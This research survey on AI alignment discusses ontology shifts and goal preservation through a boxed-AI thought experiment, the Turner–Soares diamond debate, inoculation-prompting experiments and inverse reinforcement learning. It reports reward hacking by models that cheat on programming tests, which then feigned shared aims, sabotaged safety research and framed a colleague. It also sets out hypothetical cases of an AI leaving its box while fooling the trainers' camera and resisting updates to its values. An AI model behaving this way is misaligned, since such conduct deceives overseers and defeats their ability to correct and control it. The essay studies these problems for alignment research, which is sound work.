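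The argument also requires the classical model to predict that the AI would leave the box if it reasoned in quantum terms. Classical physics alone can't predict this, so the AI would need a model of its own thinking to predict that it would interpret "inside" so loosely that it left. But learning that an argument for staying is unsound doesn't give the AI a reason to leave. It would leave only if something outside attracted it.

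If the AI correctly predicts that quantum reasoning would keep it inside, it loses its reason for avoiding such reasoning, but no harm follows. The danger is that this prediction is wrong. Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that no agent has a perfect model, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. So an agent that would never knowingly change its utility function may still choose an action that changes it. Adopting a new world model could be such an action.

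### A model that favors itself

Sotala also notes that an agent that uses its current model to decide which model to use next can get stuck with one that always predicts the best results from keeping it. He gives the example of people with strongly non-reductionist views, who may find a highly reductionist view obviously crazy, and vice versa. He therefore suggests a simple learning mechanism outside the models. It would record how much reward the agent has obtained with each model in each kind of situation, and favor the most successful. He speculates that the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions, do this for people, but he had seen no study with evidence for it.

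This mechanism might prevent an agent from getting stuck, but it also weakens the argument about the box. In that argument, the AI keeps the classical model because the model predicts bad results from giving it up, but the mechanism can override such predictions. Suppose the trainers send rewards whenever their camera shows the AI in the box, and the AI uses quantum physics to find a way to leave without changing the picture. The AI could then earn its usual reward while doing as it liked outside, so the record of rewards would no longer favor the classical model.

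Sotala wanted to prevent this by making reward depend partly on the AI's world model, as Hibbard had proposed. Leaving the box by redefining it would then count as self-delusion. But the designers would first have to tie the reward to the classical model, which is much of what the argument was meant to explain. A reader objected that this shifts the challenge to writing a utility function that is defined in terms of a poor early model but will still be right when the AI is far more intelligent. Sotala agreed this was a key problem.

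He had deliberately left the method open. He mainly had in mind a kind of childhood for the AI, in which programmers would gradually increase its abilities and give it feedback on what was good or bad. He accepted that this might not be feasible if the AI became very capable very quickly.

The comparison with the physicist has a similar weakness. A physicist who jumps will break bones and feel pain, whatever definition of location they use. Sotala includes this in his explanation, and adds that a broken body would prevent the physicist from doing almost anything else. An AI that leaves its box may experience nothing comparable. The trainers could punish it with negative reward, but only if they noticed it had left.

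People also come to value things for their own sake after being rewarded for them. Sotala gives the example of children whose parents praise them for sharing toys and who eventually share without praise. A trained AI might similarly come to value being in the box. But several concepts of the box could fit its training, and it might value any of them.

We can't tell from the physicist's behavior which model they use. Quantum mechanics, like classical mechanics, predicts that someone who jumps from the sixth floor will hit the ground. A physicist who used quantum mechanics for everything, and sensibly translated it into everyday terms, would stay away from the window just like one who kept a classical model for such decisions.

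### Using several levels at once

An AI could use different models for different scales and compare their results. Engineers often check a computer simulation by rerunning it at a higher resolution, and trust the result if it hardly changes. A reader suggested that an AI do the same with its world models. It would plan with the model that best suited the problem and check the plan with more detailed ones. If two neighboring models led to different decisions, it would try to understand why before continuing.

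The boxed AI's ordinary plans would pass this check. If it planned to roll to the left side of the box, classical and quantum physics would both predict that it stayed inside. But if it planned to fire single electrons at a very thin wall, classical physics might predict that they would all bounce back, and quantum physics that some could get through. The AI could then stop and ask its trainers whether those electrons counted as part of it.

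The comparison doesn't determine what the goal means in such cases, but it helps the AI recognize them. Because it compares decisions instead of states, it can also reveal some cases that de Blanc's translation map would not mark as doubtful. However, the AI has to run the detailed model at least some of the time, and it will miss any problem that depends on physics that neither model includes.

### Preferences over events

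Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticizes the common assumption that a utility function must apply to the lowest level of the agent's model, which describes the whole universe in terms of its basic constituents. If these are quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on descriptions of quarks. If the agent later concludes that the basic constituents are something else, it needs a new detector.

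Demski proposes instead to assign utilities to events that the agent can think about, such as "the AI is in the box". The proposal uses axioms associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assume that the agent can always describe an event in more detail. The agent never has to consider a complete world. Tables and quarks have equal status, because the agent infers both from its sensory experience.

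The utilities must be consistent with each other. If events *X* and *Y* can't both happen, then

*U*(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*)*U*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*U*(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)].

Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.6 and utility 10 to being in the box with the door shut, and probability 0.2 and utility 6 to being in the box with the door open. The utility of being in the box is then (6 + 1.2) / 0.8 = 9.

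When this AI learns quantum mechanics, it can keep the event "in the box" and its utility of 9. But it has no utilities for the more detailed events it can now distinguish, and the formula restricts these only loosely. Suppose 99.9% of the probability of being in the box belongs to familiar states and 0.1% to strange quantum states. The AI could give both kinds a utility of 9, or it could give the strange states −91 and the familiar ones about 9.1. Both choices satisfy the formula, but they would make the AI behave very differently if it ever had the chance to enter a strange state.

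A reviewer of Demski's proposal agreed that the ontology problem was real but saw only a hint of a solution, because Demski had not specified the language in which the agent states its propositions or how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also saw no need to give up utility functions, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can deal with ontology while keeping them, although it has its own limitations. Demski's idea does explain how an agent could have preferences without knowing the final theory of physics. But an AI that used quantum mechanics to calculate the probability of "in the box" would still need to decide which quantum states counted as "in the box".

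### The case that understanding unsettles goals

Some writers think an agent that can replace its model of the world would be unlikely to keep its goal. They often present this as a challenge to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals that are too complex for the agent to use and goals that concern the agent's own intelligence.

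Armstrong says the thesis is about which agents can exist, not about how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. A diamond maximizer that understands quantum physics could exist even if no agent that started out believing in indivisible atoms would ever become one.

Defenders of the thesis usually rely on a separate argument for the claim that goals last, which Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the *finality argument*. According to this argument, an agent judges every action by its present goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent won't change it.

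Totschnig objects that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world. An agent that maximizes paperclips must eventually decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Stating the goal in precise technical terms doesn't avoid the difficulty, because those terms depend on scientific theories. For example, scientists define the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second. If their theories of light or time turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret a goal stated in metres.

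Totschnig asks how we would carry out an old instruction about phlogiston, the aether or a "vital force". We could interpret it as the people who wrote it did, and conclude that nobody can fulfil it. Or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known what we know. Judges face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

Defenders can reply that the goal at least stays the same in name, and that careful wording might still give the AI's designers some control. Totschnig quotes a passage in which Bostrom accepts that an AI may go through ontological crises. Bostrom hopes the AI's final value will stay essentially the same while the AI comes to understand it better, but says that how to achieve this is an open question. Totschnig thinks this hope is misplaced, because we can't predict how an AI that learns for itself will come to see the world.

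The meaning of a goal need not change very much, even though its wording can't fix that meaning forever. When scientists adopted the present definition of the metre in 1983, they chose it to match the old metre as closely as they could measure, so existing rulers remained correct. An agent that wanted to preserve its goal could revise its definitions in the same way. It would have little to preserve if the goal were about something that doesn't exist, such as phlogiston. Totschnig admits that any estimate of how far an agent's understanding will shift is speculative.

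Totschnig also makes an argument he considers incontrovertible, that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would not pursue a goal just because somebody gave it one. This argument is less convincing, because an agent can understand a norm without following it. An AI could read everything philosophers have written about justified goals and use it only to predict what philosophers will say. Armstrong notes that we don't expect a cruise missile to refuse to explode because people will die, and asks whether a much more intelligent bomb would be different. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a rigid idea of a paperclip, but is not convinced that this makes one impossible.

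Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, starts from how people cope with new ideas. He argues that a person has a shifting collection of selves rather than a single utility function. The self that thinks about a new theory in the morning differs from the one that returns to it later, hungry. Some selves cope better than others, and their values mix as they merge. People survive ontological crises because their values are loose enough to change. If only minds with such loose values can survive these crises, then any AI capable of radical science must also be open to changes in its values. An AI that kept a fixed goal of making paperclips could then not make the discoveries it needed to overpower us, and we could anticipate the threat and destroy it.

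Gillis doesn't rule out that another kind of mind could survive such a crisis. Sotala's AI would be a counterexample if it worked, since it would do its science with one model and keep its goal in another. An AI may also be able to make important discoveries without any crisis. Gillis mentions protein folding as an example of pioneering science, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict protein structures very accurately without having to revise a goal, though it did so within established chemistry and so isn't a counterexample to the claim about radical science. Gillis also admits that the conclusion offers little reassurance, because a paperclip maximizer could drift to some stranger goal and then become dangerous.

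Armstrong argues that if an agent expected greater intelligence to make it lose its goal, it would look for a way to prevent this. For example, it could consult an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. A less intelligent system with the original goal could ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the action that best served that goal. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence is incompatible with some goals must explain why this arrangement would fail.

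This seems a good reply to people who expect all intelligent agents to converge on the same morality. But it doesn't solve the problem of ontology, because the less intelligent system must be able to tell which answers suit its goal. If the oracle describes outcomes as quantum states and the goal is to stay in a box, something still has to translate between the two. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems of this general kind, but leaves them aside.

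### How people cope with a new ontology

Many people have learned that the world is very different from what they thought, and most carried on much as before. The computer engineer Wei Dai discussed why in 2012, using the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function applies to everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces the robot's world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the kind of input it needs, so it produces an error and the robot stops working.

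People still function after they study physics, and Wei Dai's explanation is that they never fully switch to the physical model of the world. They keep their values and still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and they treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. They add a few rules for using physics when it helps, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

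This is close to what Sotala expects the AI to do. But people can't run a particle-by-particle model of their daily lives, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do if they could. Wei Dai also doubted that the human approach would work in a future where one person might have countless copies or minds might merge into groups without clear boundaries. We would then have to decide what counted as a self or another person, and there might be no principled way to translate our values.

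An entry on LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai was not convinced, because an ontology of gods, people and matter differs much less from one with only people and matter than from one made of particles. Still, losing a single item from an ontology can matter a great deal if a person's goals depend on it.

One reader who responded to Wei Dai had become depressed after concluding that the universe had no meaning, and took about two weeks to understand why and find other reasons to live. Another had never found it harder to eat apples after learning that they consist of atoms. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a new ontology is more disruptive when it removes something a goal depends on. Learning about atoms didn't do this, because the pleasure of eating an apple never depended on what it was made of.

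Another reader suggested that people's values and ontologies develop together in childhood and become harder to change later. When the ontology changes, adults tend to add exceptions to their old values, while children who grow up with the new one form values that suit it. If AIs work similarly, it matters whether the trainers let the boxed AI learn quantum mechanics or train a replacement on it from the start. The replacement would have no classical model to return to, so Sotala's argument would give no reason to expect it to understand the box as its predecessor did.

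## Which concept a reward is attached to

What the boxed AI does when its physics changes depends on what it learned to value before that. The trainers gave it examples instead of a definition. Suppose a sensor in the floor detects whether the AI is in the box, a program sends the AI a reward of 1 whenever the sensor reads "inside", and overseers look in now and then. Training might attach the reward to any of these concepts:

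- the AI's hardware is inside the marked region
- the overseers would say that the AI is inside
- the sensor reads "inside"
- the reward arrives

On an ordinary day, all four concepts are true or all four are false. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which several concepts fit the training examples equally well. The four differ only in unusual circumstances.

| Case | Hardware in region | Overseers would say so | Sensor reads "inside" | Reward arrives |
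|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rests in the box, as in training | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The sensor sticks at "inside" while the overseers watch the AI roll down the corridor | no | no | yes | yes |
| The reward line breaks while the AI rests in the box | yes | yes | yes | no |
| After a delivery mix-up, an identical machine stands in the box and the AI is in the workshop | no | yes | yes | yes |
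| The hardware stays in the box, but the AI's program also runs on a distant server | yes | doubtful | yes | yes |
| The AI is a tiny quantum system with *P*(*B*) = 0.95 | depends on the reading of "in" | depends on what they know | with probability 0.95 | with probability 0.95 |

The hardware concept has all the same problems as the quantum box, since "in the region" again has several readings. With the overseer concept, people have to resolve the ambiguity. Overseers are large objects that behave almost classically, so the AI can still predict what they would say, but their answer may depend on whether someone has explained wavefunctions to them. The sensor and reward concepts, which the trainers least wanted, survive new physics most easily because they carry over unchanged, as goals over sensory input do.

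Today's counterpart of the box is an agent's *authorized scope*, meaning the files, accounts and computers that its operators allow it to use. An agent can overstep this scope without having undergone an ontology shift, since it may describe the world just as its operators do.

### What might favor one concept

Bayes' rule shows why more of the same examples would not help. For two concepts *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> and a set of examples *D*,

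*P*(*C*<sub>1</sub> | *D*) / *P*(*C*<sub>2</sub> | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *C*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*D* | *C*<sub>2</sub>)] × [*P*(*C*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*C*<sub>2</sub>)].

If both concepts fit every example equally well, the first factor on the right is 1. Even a million more examples of the same kind would not change the odds, so the result depends on which concept the learner favored beforehand.

Many learners favor concepts with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a concept's prior probability, a concept that takes ten fewer bits to describe starts out 1,024 times more probable. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A program that starts with only its inputs can describe the sensor reading as a single number, but it needs a model of the whole room to describe the position of the hardware. A network that has already learned from human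 text and video probably has something like the concept of being inside a container, and training can attach reward to that concept with a small adjustment.

The training examples matter too, including accidental ones. Suppose the sensor once reads "inside" when the AI is in the corridor, and the reward arrives anyway. If we assume under either concept that one reward in a thousand is mistaken, this example favors the sensor concept over the hardware concept by a factor of 999. The trainers can cancel this effect with one deliberate example in which the sensor is wrong and they withhold the reward by hand.

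Training examples can't separate all the concepts that a reward might be attached to. Overseers who label the examples could stage cases in which a colleague is mistaken, but they can't knowingly label a case in which they are mistaken themselves. And no example could count against the concept of reward itself, because the rewarded examples are always exactly the ones in which the AI receives a reward.

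The order in which an AI learns concepts may avoid this problem. An AI can't come to value its own reward before it has a concept of it. If the AI already values being in the box by the time it understands how its training works, the better-fitting concept of reward may come too late to replace that goal.

### Training an agent to value diamonds

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, builds on this idea in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which describes how ordinary training might give an agent a lasting interest in diamonds. Turner wants an agent that makes a great many diamonds, perhaps along with other things, rather than the strict diamond maximizer of the Arbital article, which he considers an unnatural kind of agent. He counts the story as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because the story is only meant to test whether trainers can instill a goal of their choosing.

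In the story, a large network first learns to predict many kinds of data and then to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The network therefore has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. The trainers then put it in a robot and reward it for approaching a diamond. Since the network already detects diamonds, Turner expects a small change to be enough to produce the rule "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". He uses the term *shard* for an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

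The trainers also have to exclude rival concepts such as "shiny object" or "gem". They replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or something small, and penalize the robot for approaching any of these. Turner also mentions putting a label with the word "diamond" under the stone, so that the network's diamond concept is more active when the reward comes. At this stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't behave well merely to avoid correction.

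Later tasks, such as chess games and mazes, are harder, but each one ends near a diamond. The robot keeps acquiring new concepts, some perhaps alien to people. Turner argues that training nevertheless keeps strengthening the diamond concept, because it already leads the robot to the reward, and puts little pressure on the robot to form a replacement. He expects the robot to develop only a weak interest in reward itself, because it forms the concept of reward after the diamond concept has taken hold.

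Eventually the agent understands its training well enough to predict how an update would change its values. If it bases its decisions mainly on diamonds, it will avoid updates that would weaken its interest in them, as the finality argument predicts. By then it also has some interest in power, games and human approval. In Turner's story, these values combine into a single utility function that gives diamonds the most weight.

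The account depends on early learning having a lasting influence, which a commenter under Turner's post doubted. Each training step strengthens everything in the network that contributed to the right action, including the features for "shiny", "small" and "diamond". The commenter suspected that very large networks generalize well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses at once, which comes close to Bayesian learning. The order of learning would then matter less as networks grow, although larger networks usually also train on more data, which might restore the influence of early learning. If the commenter is right, the reward concept could become as influential as concepts the network learned earlier.

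Turner also thinks this kind of training avoids the question of which molecular arrangements count as diamond. The more strongly something activates the agent's diamond concept, the more strongly the agent moves towards it, so a more intelligent version would aim for futures full of typical diamonds. This seems better than a hand-written rule that counts bonds, because an agent that prefers typical diamonds has no reason to make them from carbon-11. It would work less well for the box, because an AI drawn to the most typical cases of being inside might move to the middle and stay there, much like one that maximizes *P*(*B*).

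Turner lists ontology shifts among the major open questions, and the story doesn't claim to solve them. His example is an AI that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that its program runs on many servers at once. If it valued being near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" now meant. The boxed AI would have the same problem if it found out about a second copy of its program.

### Where Turner and Soares disagree

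MIRI researcher Nate Soares replied in October 2022 that the training would fail in three ways. First, a robot that only learns to approach diamonds never learns to think, and if the trainers add tasks that require thinking, the rewards also promote goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Second, any interest in diamonds would probably come mixed with interests in glitter, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being close to diamonds. Third, once the agent became intelligent enough to reflect on these goals, there would be no reason to expect the interest in diamonds to prevail.

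Turner answered that the agent's training already included tasks that require thinking, and that it would do no harm for the agent to value understanding the world too. He agreed that the reward might attach to the wrong concepts and called this one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple measures could prevent it. He saw no reason for an interest in glitter to replace the interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it.

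Turner and Soares therefore both expect the agent to end up with several values. They disagree about whether the value that guides most of an agent's decisions during training will also guide the agent when it first revises its values. If it does, Turner's conclusion follows almost directly, because an agent that bases its decisions on getting diamonds won't choose a revision that would leave it with fewer diamonds. Soares rejects the premise. He points out that someone may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only a faint unease about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right.

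A commenter on the exchange went further and suggested that the values active while an agent reflects, such as curiosity or an interest in power, might determine which others it keeps. People do feel an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but few would make that urge one of their principles. An agent planning its future might see its interest in nearby diamonds in much the same way. Turner replied that the person who gives up mocking others does so because other strong values oppose it. Interests in diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, so an agent could satisfy both by dividing these up.

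In his reply, Turner explains how a value might survive reflection, but he grants that it would have to be active in many situations, including when the agent reflects. Neither he nor Soares had evidence to settle whether training would produce such a value. They also set different standards. Soares recalled that MIRI had posed the diamond problem to test whether anyone could reliably aim a mind at one simple target, and an agent that makes some diamonds among other things would not pass that test.

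Even if Turner is right about reflection, the agent can protect its concept of diamonds only if it can tell which changes would damage that concept. It can easily recognize an update that would make it prefer sapphires. But when it learns from new physics that carbon has different isotopes, it has to choose among several replacements for its old concept, and it can't tell from its interest in diamonds which choice would be a loss.

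### Changing the instructions, not the behavior

Experiments with language models have tested a smaller part of this dispute, namely whether trainers can influence what a network learns from a given set of rewarded answers. In *inoculation prompting*, trainers leave an unwanted behavior in the training data but add an instruction to produce it, then remove the instruction when they test or use the model.

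Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to short math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English once the instruction was removed, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals. The training answers were the same in every version. "Speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" both fitted the examples with the Spanish instruction, and the model learned something closer to the conditional rule.

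Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the answer less surprising to the model. Training changes a network to reduce its loss, which for an answer of probability *p* is −ln *p*. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 by default and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. Its loss on a Spanish answer is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction has little to correct and doesn't make Spanish the default.

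To test this explanation, they first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the only instruction. This suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, although the words "You are Bob" have nothing to do with Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is unclear why. So what the model had learned earlier affected what it learned from the same later examples, as Turner's story requires, but the effect was not very predictable.

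The experiment closest to the box comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had a 2 or less. "The customer was pleased" and "the review mentions ambiance" therefore both separated the high ratings from the low ones. The test data reversed the relationship between ambiance and rating, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse.

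The method was sensitive to wording. In a math task where the model learned to flatter users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined. In the fifth, the comparison failed because the model didn't follow instructions well enough for any of them to bring out the behavior.

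### When a model learns to cheat

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may learn only that, or it may also become more willing to deceive and cause harm in general. Researchers call the second outcome *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it in November 2025 in models they had rewarded for solving programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When an instruction presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't become misaligned more broadly. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of instruction reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%.

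Training rewarded cheating in both versions. One interpretation is that the models learned "do what a bad assistant does" in one case and "do what these instructions permit" in the other. We can't observe these concepts directly, but the difference in later behavior shows that the rewarded actions alone didn't determine what the models learned.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so no honest solution could pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned on a combined score from several tests, including one in which the model could frame a colleague to gain influence. When an instruction presented cheating as acceptable, their scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. This result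 may not generalize, since Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such an instruction in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny then asked whether a model could learn the harmless interpretation in advance. They trained one on about 56,000 artificial documents that described this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted this view in its answers and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Because the ranges don't overlap, the difference is as statistically significant as it could be with so few runs (*p* = 0.008).

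However, documents could create a new association. Another set linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't have. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents, at the scale they used, can add associations but can't reliably override existing ones. They acknowledge that they tested only one model in one environment, and that more or better documents might work.

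In the box example, this suggests that the trainers shouldn't rely on the AI's own account of what "inside" means. If they gave it a thousand essays explaining that "inside" refers to the position of its hardware, it might repeat this sincerely and still learn to value the sensor reading. They would learn more by watching what the AI does when the sensor reading doesn't match the hardware's position.

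### How far the learned condition extends

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100% of the time when their prompts contained an inoculating sentence and almost never without it. This shows that the cheating depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show which other prompts might bring it back.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on data that can lead it to identify as Adolf Hitler. During training, they told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. After training, it never identified as Hitler without this instruction, but did so about 90% of the time with the instruction or a paraphrase of it. Deleting just "well-known" or "20th-century" from the instruction prevented this.

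Other misaligned answers fell from 11% in models without inoculation to 2% in inoculated ones, but in the inoculated models they rose to 13% under some test prompts, including prompts that did not make the model identify as Hitler. The same training had thus tied one behavior to a narrow condition and another to a much wider one. Tan and colleagues had found something similar in models trained to write insecure code, where an instruction to write *secure* code could bring back the broader misalignment.

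A network's internal states may help to predict which prompts will revive a suppressed behavior. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revive it most strongly put the network in a state closer to the one it was in during training. This fits the idea that the network had attached the behavior to a region of similar situations rather than to particular wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to keep that region separate by using an invented word for the training situation, but related prompts still increased misalignment, even without the invented word.

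The models in these experiments kept the same general picture of the world, including its physics, and only their instructions changed between training and testing. The results show that models can apply a learned condition beyond the training examples in ways their trainers don't foresee, even when the ontology stays the same. An ontology shift would add cases in which the trainers' own concept is unclear.

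Riché and colleagues tried to do without an instruction. They trained a small add-on to a network, called an *adapter*, on the unwanted behavior alone. They kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on data that contained both wanted and unwanted behavior, then removed the first. In one test, the data consisted entirely of French in a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. The model learned to write ordinary French, which did not appear in this training, without reliably learning the cipher. With the basic version of the method, fewer prompts could revive the unwanted behavior, though they caution that its overall advantage is uncertain.

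All these methods require someone to identify the unwanted concept beforehand, so that they can describe it or collect examples of it. The box's trainers could do this for a faulty sensor, but until they knew about quantum mechanics, they could not do it for the meanings of "inside" that quantum mechanics makes possible. Even after learning about it, they would struggle to find useful examples, since almost all the meanings agree for anything as large as a computer.

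## Whether a learned goal transfers when the environment changes

If the trainers can't find examples that separate the rival concepts of the box, they could have the AI infer its goal from how people act. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches an expert and looks for a reward function that would make the expert's actions the best ones. An agent can then pursue that reward in places where copying the expert's movements would fail. But the inferred reward may encode facts about the environment in which the expert acted, and the agent can lose the goal when those facts change.

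A simple example is a world with a start state, a goal state *G* and two actions. At the start, action *a* leads to *G* and action *b* leaves the agent where it is. The agent can never leave *G*, and the true reward is 1 for each step there. With a discount of 0.9, being in *G* is worth 10, so taking *a* at the start is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The program might instead infer a reward that adds 9 to action *a* at the start and subtracts 1 from every step in *G*. Each step in *G* then gives 0, but *a* gives 9 immediately, so *a* is still worth 9. Waiting one step before taking *a* is worth 8.1 under either reward, so nobody could tell the two rewards apart by watching an expert in this world.

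Now swap the effects of the actions, so that *b* leads to *G* and *a* stays put.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old laws: take *a* and go to *G* | 9 | 9 |
| Old laws: repeat *b* forever | 0 | 0 |
| New laws: take *b* and go to *G* | 9 | 0 |
| New laws: repeat *a* forever | 0 | 90 |

An agent with the learned reward collects 9 each time it takes *a*. Because *a* keeps it at the start, it can repeat this forever, for a total discounted reward of 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. Going to *G* earns nothing, so the agent abandons the goal, although the same reward made it behave perfectly before the swap.

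### Why the additions cancel

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result from 1999 by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that explains the example. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* as follows:

*r̂*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

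This change, called *potential-based shaping*, never affects which behavior is best. Along a path through states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the additions come to

−Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + *γ*Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − *γ*Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*²Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − *γ*²Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + ... = −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. In the example, the start has potential 0 and *G* has potential 10, so the addition is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for moving to *G* and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each step spent there. Engineers sometimes shape rewards on purpose, because an agent learns faster if it gets some of its reward early. If the laws of motion are unknown, no other kind of addition is sure to leave the best behavior unchanged.

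The formula depends on *s*′, the state the agent reaches. The learned reward went wrong because it attached the 9 to the action *a*, which had always led to *G*. If the program had attached the 9 to the move from the start to *G*, *b* would have earned it after the swap, and the agent would still have gone to *G*.

However, recording the state reached doesn't always make a reward safe. Under the old laws, taking *a* never resulted in the agent staying at the start. A learned reward could assign 1,000 to that outcome, and nobody would notice until the swap made it happen at every step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a general theorem about such cases. If the data can't be used to distinguish a reward from one redistributed among the possible next states, with the same average under the old laws, then the data don't determine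 the best behavior under any different laws.

### Rewards that depend on state alone

Fu and colleagues avoid this by looking for a reward that depends only on the agent's current state. Shaping must then add the same amount at the start whether the agent takes *a* or *b*. The shaping formula adds 0.9Φ(*G*) − Φ(start) for *a* and 0.9Φ(start) − Φ(start) for *b*, which are equal only if *G* and the start have the same potential. The program can therefore add only the same constant to every state's reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.

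They prove this more generally under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The expert chooses somewhat at random, and the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value, so the program can learn from how often the expert takes each action.
- The old laws link all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

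An agent at the start can either stay there or reach *G* in one step, so the two states satisfy the last condition. When the conditions hold, the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant and remains correct under any laws of motion. If the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that remains correct under all laws of motion must also depend only on the state.

A reward that depends only on states can express "be inside the box". But "don't push the door" is about an action, so the reward can express it only if the state includes a record of who pushed what.

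In one experiment, the learner inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. The experimenters then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. An agent trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. An agent using a policy copied from the healthy ant didn't move forwards and scored −58.8. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward led to less than half of the achievable score.

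### Learning from several environments

Another remedy is to watch the expert again after the swap. The expert now takes *b*, but anyone maximizing the learned reward would repeat *a* forever, so the program can reject that reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition under which two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The two-state world and its swapped version meet this condition. The paper also shows that some ambiguity remains if the environment contains things that the expert's actions can't influence, as many real environments do.

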